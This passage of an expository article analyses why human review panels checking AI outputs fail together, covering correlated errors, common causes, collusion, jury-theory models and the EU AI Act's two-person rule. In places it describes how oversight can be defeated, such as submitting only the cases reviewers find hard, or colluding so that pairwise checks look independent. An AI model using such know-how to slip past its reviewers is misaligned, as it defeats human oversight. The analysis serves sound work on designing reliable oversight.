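# Correlated errors and collusion among human reviewers of AI systems, and the limits of multiplying their failure probabilities

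## Review panels and the rule of multiplying probabilities

In human review of artificial intelligence, people check what an AI system produces or proposes to do before anyone relies on it. Where a mistake would be costly, organisations often ask two or more people to judge the same case. The usual argument for extra reviewers is that their failure probabilities multiply. If each reviewer lets through one bad case in ten, two reviewers should both let through only one in a hundred, and three only one in a thousand. This arithmetic holds when the reviewers' failures are independent. But people who look at the same screen and answer to the same manager may well fail on the same cases, and they may also agree to pass something they know is wrong.

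### What reviewers do, and why there are several

A *reviewer* is a person who checks an AI system's output or proposed action and can approve or reject it. Some reviewers read finished outputs, such as a drafted letter to a patient. Others label training data by marking answers as acceptable or not. Developers train the next model on those labels, so a wrong label can cause harm long after it was made. Programmers approve actions one at a time when they let an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) run commands on a computer. A few senior people decide whether to release a finished model to the public.

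Some reviewers do not handle every case. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of human roles in AI systems, reserves the term "human overseer" for someone who monitors operations and can intervene, but whose involvement is not required for each decision. If the overseer does nothing, the action goes ahead, so their inaction has the same effect as approval and counts as such in a tally of failures.

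*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published the study in support of a product that replaces human approval with an automated check, and the testers were not working on their own code, so people may do better on systems they care about. Each tester also worked alone, so the study gives a failure rate for one reviewer but does not show whether a second would have approved the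 same command.

Organisations add that second person for two reasons, and the Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a security guideline for state agencies, gives both. A second operator will often catch the first one's mistakes, and a person bent on fraud or damage would have to win over at least one colleague. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards agency NIST, recommends that two authorised people approve privileged commands to defend against insiders. Both documents concern computer systems in general, but they carry over easily to approving an AI agent's actions, since many of the commands are the same.

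### A second person by law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of all "high-risk" systems. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the fifth paragraph adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. The organisation using the system may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

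The rule covers only systems that identify a person at a distance by comparing a face, voice or similar trait with a database. The legal definition, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. In the European Commission's example of a stadium, cameras in the walls or ceiling fall under the definition if someone uses their footage after an incident to identify offenders, but a camera at the gate does not, because visitors knowingly step in front of it.

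The two-person requirement also has an exception for systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, when the requirement would be disproportionate under EU or national law. Several of the Commission's examples of remote identification are criminal investigations, so the exception could exempt a good part of the uses the rule would otherwise cover.

The rule also does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment to the Act, moved the starting date for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline 2026* (2026). A system on the market or in service before the new starting date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities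 must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

*Recital 73* in the Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that lawmakers wanted two people because a wrong match can have significant consequences for the person concerned. It allows both people to come from the same organisation, one of them to be the system's operator, and the separate checks to be recorded by automatic log entries. Neither the paragraph nor the recital expressly bars the second person from knowing the first one's answer. A court might read "separately" more strictly, but on its face the text requires two checks and doesn't specify how far one may influence the other.

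### Misses, panels and approval rules

A *miss* is a reviewer's approval of a case that should have been rejected. Under Article 14(5), it would be the confirmation of a wrong match. The reason for the approval doesn't matter, so a tired reviewer, a deceived one and a bribed one all produce a miss if they approve such a case. The probability of a miss, written p, refers to bad cases only, so a reviewer with p = 0.1 approves ten out of every hundred cases that deserve rejection. The opposite mistake, rejecting a good case, is a wrong rejection.

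A *panel* is the group of k reviewers who judge the same case, together with the rule that combines their verdicts. *Joint failure* is the event that every reviewer on the panel misses a case, for whatever reason. How much an organisation should worry about joint failure depends on how the panel combines verdicts.

If every reviewer must approve a case, a bad case gets through only when all of them wrongly approve it. Article 14(5) works this way with two people. So does a group of overseers who each have a stop button, since the action proceeds only if nobody presses it. The drawback is that any single reviewer can block a good case.

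When a majority decides, no single reviewer can pass a bad case through carelessness or block a good one through excessive caution. This is a natural rule for labelling data, where delay and harm are both modest and the aim is to be right on average. A majority vote does not protect against an error that most of the panel share.

If one approval is enough, a bad case passes when any single reviewer misses the problem. This rule keeps work moving when reviewers are away or slow, but each additional reviewer makes the panel less safe, because anyone who wants a bad case approved only needs to find the most lenient reviewer.

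The difference in numbers is large. Suppose that the reviewers' failures satisfy *independence*: learning how some reviewers judged a case tells nothing about whether the others failed on it. Let m be the number of misses that is enough to pass a bad case. Then

P(bad case passes) = the sum, for r from m to k, of C(k, r) × pʳ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʳ

where C(k, r) is the number of ways to pick r reviewers out of k. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) uses this formula for panels of AI reviewers, and the arithmetic is the same for people. With three reviewers who each have a 0.1 probability of a miss on a bad case and a 0.1 probability of a wrong rejection on a good one, the results are as follows.

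| Approval rule | Misses that pass a bad case | Probability that a bad case passes | Probability that the panel blocks a good case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must approve | 3 | 0.001 | 0.271 |
| Majority | 2 or more | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Any one suffices | 1 or more | 0.271 | 0.001 |

Requiring every reviewer to approve lowers the panel's failure probability to 0.001 but also blocks more than a quarter of the good cases. An organisation that finds this intolerable may press its reviewers to be less strict, and then p is no longer 0.1.

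### Where the product comes from

The 0.001 in the table is an instance of the *product rule*, the estimate of joint failure that one gets by multiplying the reviewers' individual failure probabilities. To derive it, take a bad case and write M₁, M₂ and M₃ for the events that the first, second and third reviewer miss it. Whatever the reviewers are like, it is true that

P(M₁ and M₂ and M₃) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ given M₁) × P(M₃ given M₁ and M₂).

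If the reviewers are independent, the conditions after "given" make no difference. The second factor becomes P(M₂) and the third becomes P(M₃), so the probability of joint failure is p₁ × p₂ × p₃. If all k reviewers on a panel have the same p, this is pᵏ, which is 0.001 for p = 0.1 and k = 3. Independence between each pair of reviewers is not enough, because the third reviewer's chance of a miss must stay the same even after *both* of the others have missed.

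Suppose the first reviewer approves 100 of 1,000 bad cases. Multiplying the reviewers' failure probabilities gives the right answer only if the second reviewer approves just 10 of those 100. But the 100 are not a random sample of the 1,000, because they all got past the first reviewer. The product rule assumes the second reviewer is no more likely to approve them than any other bad case. It makes a stronger version of this assumption about the 10 that reach the third reviewer, since two people have already approved them.

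Separate formulas describe how the estimate changes when that assumption fails. The model in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), which describes a protocol for auditing AI agents, reduces to the simple product only if the probability of a miss from a shared cause is zero. The paper treats that zero as an assumption of the model, not a fact about reviewers.

Even if reviewers' errors are perfectly independent, the product depends on each reviewer's miss rate, p. The testers in Anthropic's study had a miss rate of 86.4%. Three independent reviewers with that rate would all approve a dangerous command about 64% of the time.

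An early published example of multiplying error rates for human checkers comes from hospital pharmacy. In *Double-Checking*, David U (2003) reprinted a medication-safety bulletin's calculation that if 5% of dispensed prescriptions contain errors and a checker misses 5% of those errors, then errors will reach patients in 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, of prescriptions. ISMP, which published the bulletin, later used the same reasoning in *Independent Double Checks* to calculate that checking would reduce a 10% error rate to 0.5%.

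This calculation multiplies the rate at which the work goes wrong by the rate at which one reviewer misses the errors, so it is not quite the product rule for a panel. For AI, the two factors are the system's error rate and a single reviewer's miss rate. Multiplying them requires no assumption of independence, provided that the miss rate is measured on errors that really occur. The pharmacy figures are weaker than they look in this respect, because one of the studies behind the 5% measured how well checkers found artificial errors that the researchers had planted in medication carts and sample orders. ISMP also lists a simulation in which a second nurse caught only 15% of wrong-patient errors with one checklist, and 80% with a checklist that included a prompt to verify the patient's identity. Miss rates evidently depend on the task and the type of error as much as on the person, and there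 is no reason to expect any of these numbers to hold for people who check AI outputs. Adding a second human reviewer adds another factor, and the result then depends on how the first reviewer's miss changes the probability that the second will miss the same error.

### Three events under one formula

People use pᵏ for at least three different events, and the p in it does not mean the same thing each time.

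In the first, the reviewers all make the same honest error and approve the case. Here p is a rate of human error, which tests with planted errors try to measure. U's column, drawing on the human-factors researcher John Senders, separates slips that arise in one person's mind from errors that the task causes. One pharmacist's miscalculation doesn't make another more likely to make the same one, but a screen that displays decimal points badly is likely to mislead both, even if they check separately. So multiplying their error rates might be roughly right for slips but badly wrong for errors caused by the screen.

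The reviewers may instead each be corrupt without knowing about the others. For example, one may have taken a bribe while another wants to damage the company. Now p is the probability that a reviewer would knowingly pass the case, which depends on recruitment, temptation and the chance of getting caught, and hardly at all on eyesight or attention. If one reviewer in a hundred is corrupt, and each reviewer's corruption is independent of the others', both members of a panel of two will be corrupt one time in 10,000. An outsider who bribes the whole panel would invalidate this calculation, even if the reviewers never communicate with each other.

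*Collusion* is an agreement, spoken or tacit, between reviewers to pass something they know should be rejected. Their failures then come from a single agreement, so they cannot be multiplied as separate events. The probability of that agreement need not follow from how each person would behave alone, because someone who would never pass a bad case alone might do so with a willing colleague. The Missouri guideline rests on the principle that malicious collusion is "much less likely" than misconduct by one person. That may be true, but it is a far weaker claim than the product rule. If one reviewer in 100 would misbehave alone, and two reviewers would collude in one case out of 200, collusion is the rarer event but still fifty times as frequent as the 1 in 10,000 that multiplication gives.

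All three events appear in an approval log as a row of approvals on a case that should have failed, but each requires different evidence. A test with planted errors can estimate how often honest reviewers slip, but it reveals little about bribery and next to nothing about agreements between colleagues. An organisation that puts the test result into pᵏ and calls the answer the risk of joint failure has at best estimated one of the three risks, and the product may not describe even that one.

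## What the joint probability can be when reviewers are not independent

The probability that all the reviewers miss a bad case is the first reviewer's miss probability times each later reviewer's probability of missing it given that everyone before them has missed it. This identity, the chain rule, holds whether the cause is honest error, separate corruption or collusion, and the product rule is its special case for independent reviewers. Suppose that three reviewers each miss 10% of all bad cases, but the second misses 30% of those the first missed, and the third misses 60% of those both missed. The probability of joint failure is then 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.018, which is consistent with the individual miss rates but eighteen times the 0.001 that the product rule gives.

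### Limits that hold under any dependence

The individual miss rates do limit the joint failure probability. Suppose three reviewers each miss 100 of 1,000 bad cases, so p = 0.1. If they all miss the same 100 cases, the probability that all three miss a case is also 0.1. It can't be higher, because every joint failure is one of each reviewer's 100 misses. If the miss rates differ, the lowest one is the upper limit. If no two reviewers miss the same case, the joint failure probability is 0.

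Zero is not always possible, however. A case escapes joint failure only if someone catches it, and the number of cases that the panel catches cannot exceed the sum of the reviewers' individual catches. Putting the two limits together gives

max(0, p₁ + … + pₖ − (k − 1)) ≤ P(joint failure) ≤ the smallest of p₁, …, pₖ

These are the Boole–Fréchet inequalities, and tightening them requires knowing more than the individual rates. Salako (2025), in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, proves results of this kind by rearranging overlapping blocks, much like the marks above, to maximize their overlap.

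If three reviewers each miss a problem with probability 0.1, the probability that all three miss it can be anywhere from 0 to 0.1, so it can be up to a hundred times the product, 0.001. With five such reviewers, the product falls to 0.00001 but the upper limit stays at 0.1. Adding a reviewer lowers that limit only if their miss rate is lower than that of everyone already on the panel.

For poor reviewers, the joint failure rate cannot exceed the product of the individual rates by nearly as large a factor. The testers in Anthropic's study of dangerous commands missed 86.4% of them. Three reviewers with that miss rate catch at most 3 × 136 = 408 of every 1,000 commands between them, so all three miss at least 592, however their errors are correlated. The most they can all miss is 864, only about a third more than the 645 given by the product. The possible factor is largest for careful reviewers,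 whose low miss rates make the product look most reassuring.

Salako's formulas also cover panels in which fewer misses are enough to pass a bad case. For three reviewers with p = 0.1 they give these ranges:

| Approval rule | Lowest possible probability that a bad case passes | Under independence | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must approve | 0 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Majority | 0 | 0.028 | 0.15 |
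| Any one suffices | 0.1 | 0.271 | 0.3 |

In the worst case, a majority vote among three reviewers misses more cases than a single reviewer would. This happens when a different pair of reviewers misses each of three separate groups of 50 cases. Each reviewer then misses only 100 cases, but the majority is wrong on 150. Real reviewers are unlikely to divide their misses so neatly. When any one approval is enough, overlapping misses help, because a bad case is then more likely to be missed by all three reviewers or by none.

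### Two reviewers and the correlation between their misses

To say more than this, one needs some measure of how the misses go together. For two reviewers, a single number is enough. Score each reviewer 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The covariance of the two scores is the probability that both miss, minus p₁p₂. Dividing it by the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)), gives the *error correlation* ρ, which is 0 for unrelated misses and 1 for misses that always coincide. Rearranged, the definition gives the joint probability:

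P(M₁ and M₂) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If both reviewers have the same error probability p, the joint probability becomes p² + ρp(1 − p). Dividing by p gives the *conditional error probability*, p + ρ(1 − p), which is the chance that the second reviewer misses a case that the first has missed.

A correlation of ρ = 0.1 between two reviewers' failures matters more as their individual miss rate, p, falls. At p = 0.1 it raises joint failure from 0.01 to 0.019, which is nearly double but perhaps tolerable. At p = 0.01 the increase is about elevenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0011, and at p = 0.001 it is about a hundredfold. The product p² shrinks with the square of p, while the term added by correlation shrinks only about in proportion to p, so at low miss rates almost all of the joint failure comes from the correlation. An organisation that trains its reviewers from p = 0.1 down to p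 = 0.01 expects a hundredfold reduction in joint failure from a panel of two, but if ρ stays at 0.1, the reduction is only about seventeenfold.

The same value of ρ can also mean different things for different pairs, because ρ can reach 1 only if both reviewers have the same miss rate. Suppose one reviewer has a miss rate of 0.1, a better one has a miss rate of 0.01, and the weaker reviewer misses everything the stronger one misses. The weaker reviewer then adds no protection, yet ρ is only about 0.30. A ρ of 0.30 therefore doesn't show that two reviewers are mostly independent.

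### One event that makes everyone fail

For three or more reviewers, ρ no longer determines the joint probability, so we also have to assume something about why the misses are correlated. The simplest assumption is a *common cause*, a single condition that makes several reviewers fail at once. Suppose an approval screen cuts off the end of long commands, and the dangerous part of a command is sometimes in the part cut off. When it is, all the reviewers will approve the command, however carefully they read.

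The *common-shock model* describes this with two numbers. With probability s, a shock occurs and every reviewer misses the case. Otherwise, each reviewer misses it independently with a residual probability q. Therefore

p = s + (1 − s)q

P(joint failure) = s + (1 − s)qᵏ

The *beta factor*, β = s/p, is the share of one reviewer's misses that come from the shock. Reliability engineers use it for redundant equipment. If p = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the shock has probability s = 0.01, and each reviewer's miss rate without the shock is q = 0.09/0.99, or about 0.0909. Three reviewers then fail together with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0909³, about 0.0107, and five with probability about 0.0100. The product rule gives 0.001 and 0.00001. A shock that causes only a tenth of each reviewer's misses therefore makes the product rule's estimate too low by a factor of about 11 for three reviewers and about 1,000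 for five.

The chain rule shows why extra reviewers stop helping. The first reviewer misses 10% of bad cases, and the second misses 18% of those the first missed. The third, fourth and fifth miss 59%, 94% and 99% of the bad cases that reach them. All five are equally careful, but each miss makes it more likely that a shock has occurred and that nobody on the panel could have caught the case. The probability of a shock is 10% after one miss, 55% after two and 93% after three. As k grows, qᵏ approaches zero and the joint failure probability approaches s.

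The panel's joint failure probability can fall below s only if the shock leaves at least one reviewer unaffected. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* proves this for AI auditors that share a model or tools with the system they audit, and the arithmetic is the same for people. In the example, suppose an outsider with p = 0.1 reads the full command in a separate log, and their misses are independent of everyone else's. One ordinary reviewer and this outsider fail together with probability 0.01, as low as the joint failure probability of an unlimited number of reviewers who all use the faulty screen. Adding the outsider to the panel of three lowers its joint failure probability from 0.0107 to 0.00107. The paper treats such complete independence as an ideal, and even its best combination of auditors falls short of it on faults that no mechanical check can settle.

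### Cases that differ in difficulty

Reviewers can fail together even when nothing breaks and nobody talks to anybody. It is enough that some cases are harder than others.

Let θ be the probability that a reviewer picked at random from the pool misses a particular case. It may be close to 0 for a command that plainly deletes a database and close to 1 for one whose effect depends on an obscure setting. If the reviewers judge separately, all k miss that case with probability θᵏ. The panel faces a whole mixture of cases, so

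p = the mean of θ

P(joint failure) = the mean of θᵏ

The mean of θ^k is at least as large as the mean of θ raised to the power k, and for k of two or more they are equal only if θ never varies. So in this *mixture model*, the product rule either gives the exact probability of joint failure or underestimates it.

Suppose that reviewers miss 1% of the easy cases, which make up 90% of the total, and 91% of the hard ones. Their average miss rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.1, the same as before. But three reviewers fail together with probability 0.9 × 0.01³ + 0.1 × 0.91³, or about 0.075. That is about 75 joint failures in 1,000 bad cases, nearly all of them hard, compared with the one predicted by the product rule.

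Adding reviewers lowers the joint failure probability because each has a 9% chance of catching a hard case, but it falls slowly. This panel would need 49 reviewers to reach the 0.001 that the product rule gives for three.

The product rule holds within each group. Among hard cases, for example, the three reviewers all fail together with probability 0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91. The error comes from averaging the failure rates across groups before multiplying them. If an organisation could sort its cases into groups of equal difficulty, it could apply the product rule in each group and then average the results. Any variation that remained within a group would still cause a smaller error of the same kind.

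The probability of joint failure also depends on the mix of cases. If hard cases rise from 10% to 20% of the total, the average miss rate rises from 0.1 to 0.19 and joint failure doubles to 0.15, with no change in the reviewers' skill. Someone who knows which kind of case is hard and wants to get a bad one past the panel will submit only that kind and succeed about three times in four.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out this model for NASA in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Engineers at the time hoped to make flight software safer by having separate teams write versions of a program and combining the versions' outputs by vote. For a given input, Eckhardt and Lee defined θ as the share of a population of programmers whose version would fail. They proved that randomly chosen versions fail independently if and only if θ is the same for practically all inputs, which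 they thought unlikely in most applications.

Two coins each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely and both coins are tossed under the same one, each coin has an overall probability of 0.5 of landing tails. But the probability of two tails is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, rather than the 0.25 given by multiplying the coins' overall probabilities. The coins don't influence each other, but they share a condition, as reviewers share a case.

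Eckhardt and Lee also showed that a small amount of variation in θ can matter a lot when failures are rare. In one of their examples, there are no failures on about 99% of inputs, and on the worst inputs only 10% of versions fail. The average failure probability is 0.0002. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would bring the system's failure probability below one in a billion. With the varying θ, it takes seventeen versions. The distribution was hypothetical, because nobody had measured a real one. It still shows that a low failure rate is not evidence of independence, which depends on how θ varies around its average.

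*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a later survey, concludes that the assumption that versions fail independently has proved untenable, so engineers must assess the actual dependence, which is hard. Its evidence comes from programs, and a program that fails on an input will fail on it again under exactly the same circumstances, whereas a tired person may miss a case today and catch it tomorrow. The mixture model covers both, since θ can allow for any amount of chance in each person's performance, but the dependence measured between programs is weak evidence of how large the dependence is between people.

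### Why one correlation is not enough

The common-shock model is itself a mixture, with θ = 1 in 1% of cases and θ = 0.0909 in the others, so it is easy to compare with other patterns of difficulty.

In any mixture model, ρ equals the variance of θ divided by p(1 − p), so it depends only on the means of θ and θ². The probability that three reviewers all fail depends on the mean of θ³, which those two means do not determine. *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures*, which applies the same mathematics to borrowers who default together, states that fixing the joint probabilities of N interchangeable units takes N conditions. The miss rate p and the correlation ρ provide two conditions, which is enough for two reviewers, but three reviewers require a third.

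A standard choice for θ is the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. (This β has nothing to do with the beta factor.) *Correlation Structures of Correlated Binomial Models and Implied Default Distribution* gives the formulas p = α/(α + β) and ρ = 1/(α + β + 1). With parameters 1 and 9, p is 0.1 and ρ is 1/11, or 0.0909. The common-shock example has exactly the same p and the same ρ. For three reviewers the beta distribution gives

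P(joint failure) = (1/10) × (2/11) × (3/12) ≈ 0.0045

and each further reviewer adds a factor to the series: 4/13, 5/14 and so on.

| Reviewers | Product rule | Beta distribution (1, 9) | Common shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0182 | 0.0182 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0045 | 0.0107 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0005 | 0.0100 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.00001 | 0.0100 |

The two models give the same joint probability for two reviewers, because p and ρ determine it, but they differ for three or more. Under the beta distribution, a fifth reviewer still catches nearly two-thirds of what the first four let through, while under the common shock the fifth catches almost nothing. An organisation that knows only p and ρ therefore can't tell whether to hire more reviewers or look for the faulty screen.

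*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), a proposal for governing large populations of AI agents, uses another formula, ρp + (1 − ρ)pᵏ, for the probability that all k evaluators fail. This amounts to assuming that with probability ρ the evaluators all give one shared verdict, which is wrong with probability p, and that otherwise they err independently. For three reviewers with p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.0909, the formula gives 0.0100, slightly less than the common-shock model gives.

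With these values of p and ρ, mixture models give a probability between 0.0033 and 0.0107 that three reviewers fail together. The low end comes from a model in which no reviewer ever misses 45% of the bad cases and each reviewer has an 18% chance of missing each of the rest. Even this figure is more than three times the product of the individual failure probabilities. The high end comes from the common-shock model. For five reviewers, the same two models give 0.0001 and 0.0100, a ratio of almost a hundred. A cautious organisation that had measured only p and ρ could use the common-shock figure as a worst case, provided that its reviewers are interchangeable and judge separately.

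*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* reports a similar comparison, which Taiko Toeda suggested after replicating the paper's calculations. It uses p = 0.1 and a much higher correlation of about 0.44, inferred from a panel of nine AI judges. For nine reviewers, the common-shock model gives a joint failure probability of 4.64%, and a beta distribution with the same p and ρ gives 0.94%. The smallest panel for which the two models differ has three reviewers, where they give 4.65% and 3.20%. A third model, in which all reviewers are certain to miss the same 1% of cases, gives 3.33% for three reviewers. It would take a great deal of data to tell 3.33% from 3.20%, but as more reviewers are added, the joint failure probability keeps falling under the beta distribution and never drops below 1% under the third model.

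Credit analysts have run into the same difficulty. *Portfolio-Size Constraints on Default Correlation* (2026) points out that distributions of a shared default probability can have the same mean but give different chances of severe losses. *Correlation Structures of Correlated Binomial Models and Implied Default Distribution* compared three standard models with the pattern of defaults implied by a credit index. All three fitted poorly, even though each had an adjustable default probability and default correlation. Early in the study of software, Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how the chance of a shared error varies from input to input.

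On the other hand, *Machine learning techniques in joint default assessment* (2022) found that p and ρ matter most for the total number of defaults outside the extreme percentiles. That finding is useful to a lender estimating losses in an ordinary year, but not for a panel in which everyone must approve, because a miss by every reviewer at once is an extreme event.

### Independent in pairs but not as a panel

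Even when ρ is zero, p and ρ do not always determine the joint probability. If an organisation checks its three reviewers two at a time and finds no correlation in any pair, it still cannot conclude that the product rule is safe, because all three may fail together more or less often than the rule predicts.

It isn't, as the following 1,000 bad cases show:

- All three reviewers miss 10 cases.
- Exactly one reviewer misses 270 cases, 90 for each of the three.
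- Nobody misses the other 720.

Suppose three reviewers check the same 1,000 cases. All three miss the same 10, and each also misses 90 that the other two catch. Each reviewer then misses 100 cases, so the individual failure probability p is 0.1. Any two reviewers both miss 10 cases, a fraction of 0.01, which equals 0.1 × 0.1, so every pair is independent and every pairwise correlation ρ is zero. But whenever two reviewers miss a case, the third misses it too. The probability that all three fail is therefore 0.01, ten times the 0.001 given by multiplying their individual failure probabilities.

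The joint failure probability can also be lower than the product of the individual probabilities. Suppose each of the three pairs of reviewers misses 10 cases that the third reviewer catches, each reviewer alone misses another 80, and nobody misses the remaining 730. Again p is 0.1 and every ρ is zero, but no case gets past all three reviewers.

The reviewers in both examples are *pairwise* independent but not *mutually* independent. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2020) traces one of the earliest examples of this difference to Sergei Bernstein, and studies how far probabilities can vary when we know only that the pairs are independent. For three reviewers with p = 0.1, the joint probability can range from 0 to 0.01, and the two examples above are the ends of that range.

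The mixture model cannot produce a panel in which every pair looks independent but the whole panel is not. In that model, zero correlation in a pair means that θ has zero variance, so every case is equally hard and the whole panel is independent. Eckhardt and Lee's proof uses this step. So if interchangeable reviewers really do judge separately, checking the pairs is enough in principle. The pattern with ten joint failures requires something that involves all three people at once. An agreement to pass certain cases only when all three take part could contribute to it, but their honest misses would also have to coincide less often than chance for the pairs to look independent. Ordinary carelessness is unlikely to produce this combination, but people who knew that someone was comparing them in pairs might have a reason to try.

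### When the product is too pessimistic

So far, dependence has mostly made joint failure more likely than the product of the reviewers' individual failure probabilities. Joint failure is less likely than the product when each reviewer is less likely to miss a problem that the other has missed, which can happen if they are good at different things.

Suppose half of the bad cases contain a security flaw and half contain a medical error. A security engineer misses 1% of the security flaws and 19% of the medical errors, and a doctor's miss rates are the reverse. Each has an average miss rate of 0.1, so the product rule gives 0.01. But one of them is strong on each kind of case, so both miss it with probability 0.01 × 0.19 = 0.0019. This is about a fifth of the rate the product rule gives, and ρ is −0.09.

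Two reviewers from a single pool cannot show this effect on average, because they share one θ and a variance is never negative. The engineer and the doctor have separate miss probabilities, θ₁ and θ₂, for each case. If they judge separately,

P(M₁ and M₂) = the mean of θ₁θ₂ = p₁p₂ + the covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

The product rule overestimates joint failure when this covariance is negative, which happens when the cases that are hard for one reviewer tend to be easy for the other. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller's 1989 generalisation of Eckhardt and Lee's theory, applied the idea to programs that teams develop with deliberately different methods, and showed that such diversity makes simultaneous failure less probable. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, which builds on both models, adds that a negative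 covariance would make a system more reliable than independence predicts, but considers a zero or positive covariance more likely. Even then, joint failure is no more likely with different methods than with Eckhardt and Lee's single pool, if difficulty varies equally from case to case under each method.

A particular pair from a single pool may also do better than the pool's average. Eckhardt and Lee mention two versions of a program that fail on entirely different inputs and so never fail together. Two colleagues who joined by the same route and trained on the same course may similarly have blind spots that do not overlap. An organisation could learn this only by testing that pair, and the result would not apply to their replacements.

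The correlation also has a lower limit. For two reviewers with p = 0.1, the limit is ρ = −0.11, reached when they never miss the same case. A negative correlation this weak is hard to detect in a small test, and a common cause easily outweighs it. If the faulty approval screen from the earlier example hides the problem from both the engineer and the doctor in 1% of cases, their joint failure probability rises from 0.0019 to 0.0119, more than six times as high.

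## Majority votes when voters' errors are correlated

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how often a majority vote would be right, assuming that voters were independent. This started the field of jury theory, where researchers have since studied how far his answer holds when voters' errors are correlated.

### Condorcet's theorem

Jury theory counts correct verdicts instead of misses. A voter's *competence*, written c here, is the probability of a correct verdict, so for bad cases c = 1 − p. In the modern form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), Condorcet's theorem has these assumptions:

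- There are two possible verdicts, and one of them is correct.
- Every voter has the same competence, and it is greater than one half.
- The voters are correct or incorrect independently of each other.

The probability of a correct majority then rises toward 1 as the (odd) number of voters grows. If 11 voters are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 92% of the time.

The reason is the law of large numbers. As the group grows, the share of correct votes settles close to c, and if c is above one half, that share is almost certain to be a majority. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that with 100,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time, the majority would be right with probability about 0.99999999987. They think no real electorate is that reliable, and they attribute the unrealistic result to the independence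 assumption.

By the same law, a majority vote is less accurate than a single voter when the voters are usually wrong. At the 86.4% miss rate in Anthropic's study, a majority of three independent testers would approve about 95% of the dangerous commands. The same testers could still look highly competent on average, because if 99 requests in 100 are harmless, someone who approves everything is right 99% of the time. A majority vote helps catch bad cases only if voters judge those cases correctly more than half the time.

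A majority vote can also do worse than its best member when reviewers differ in competence. Suppose a careful reviewer misses 5% of bad cases and an organisation adds two colleagues who each miss 20%. Even if all three err independently, their majority misses 5.6%, more than the careful reviewer would miss alone.

### Voters who copy a leader

*Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (Boland, Proschan and Tong, 1989) introduced two models of dependent voters, for both juries and machines that work as long as most of their components do. One has become the standard model of an opinion leader. The leader reaches a verdict with competence c. Each voter also reaches a private verdict with competence c, but with fixed probability π discards it and copies the leader.

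If the leader is wrong, a voter can be right only by not copying and by judging correctly, which has probability (1 − π)c. A large panel will therefore overrule a mistaken leader only if (1 − π)c is greater than one half, which means that

π < 1 − 1/(2c)

For c = 0.9 the limit is 4/9, or about 0.44. Below this limit, the probability that the majority is correct still approaches 1 as the panel grows. Above it, a very large panel repeats every mistake the leader makes, so it is wrong on 10% of cases, the same rate as a single reviewer.

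Suppose three reviewers with p = 0.1 each copy the leader half the time. Their majority misses 6.4% of bad cases, compared with 2.8% under independence. Enlarging the panel to five lowers this to about 6.0%, but adding more reviewers slowly raises it towards 10%. If every reviewer must approve, three reviewers all miss 1.7% of bad cases, seventeen times the product rule's figure. Each extra reviewer lowers that rate, because one person who ignores the leader and catches the problem is enough to stop the case.

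*To Lead or to be Led* (Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2024) extends the model to voters of unequal competence, a leader of any quality and more than two options. With two verdicts and equal voters, its limit on copying reduces to the one above. The paper also bounds the number of voters needed for a given reliability. For c = 0.9 and a copying probability of 0.3, which is safely below the limit, the tighter bound guarantees that the majority of 69 or more voters is right 99% of the time. The bound is cautious, since about two dozen voters would be enough in this simple case. If the voters were independent, five would be enough.

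The limit on copying does not depend on the leader's competence. In practice, the amount of copying probably does, since people have more reason to follow a colleague who is usually right. *Are good leaders truly good?* (2023) treats the leader as a source of information and shows that Condorcet's theorem can fail because the leader is reliable. Deferring to its best member may therefore harm a panel more than having a member nobody trusts.

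Boland and his co-authors also compared direct votes with indirect ones, in which groups vote first and each group then casts one vote. The direct vote is better when voters are independent and equally competent, but dependence can reverse this. Suppose fifteen reviewers each miss 10% of bad cases. Nine of them work in one office and always give the same verdict, while the other six work in two offices of three and judge independently. In a direct vote the nine always win, so the panel misses 10%. If each office casts one vote, the panel misses 0.6%.

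### A limit on the average correlation

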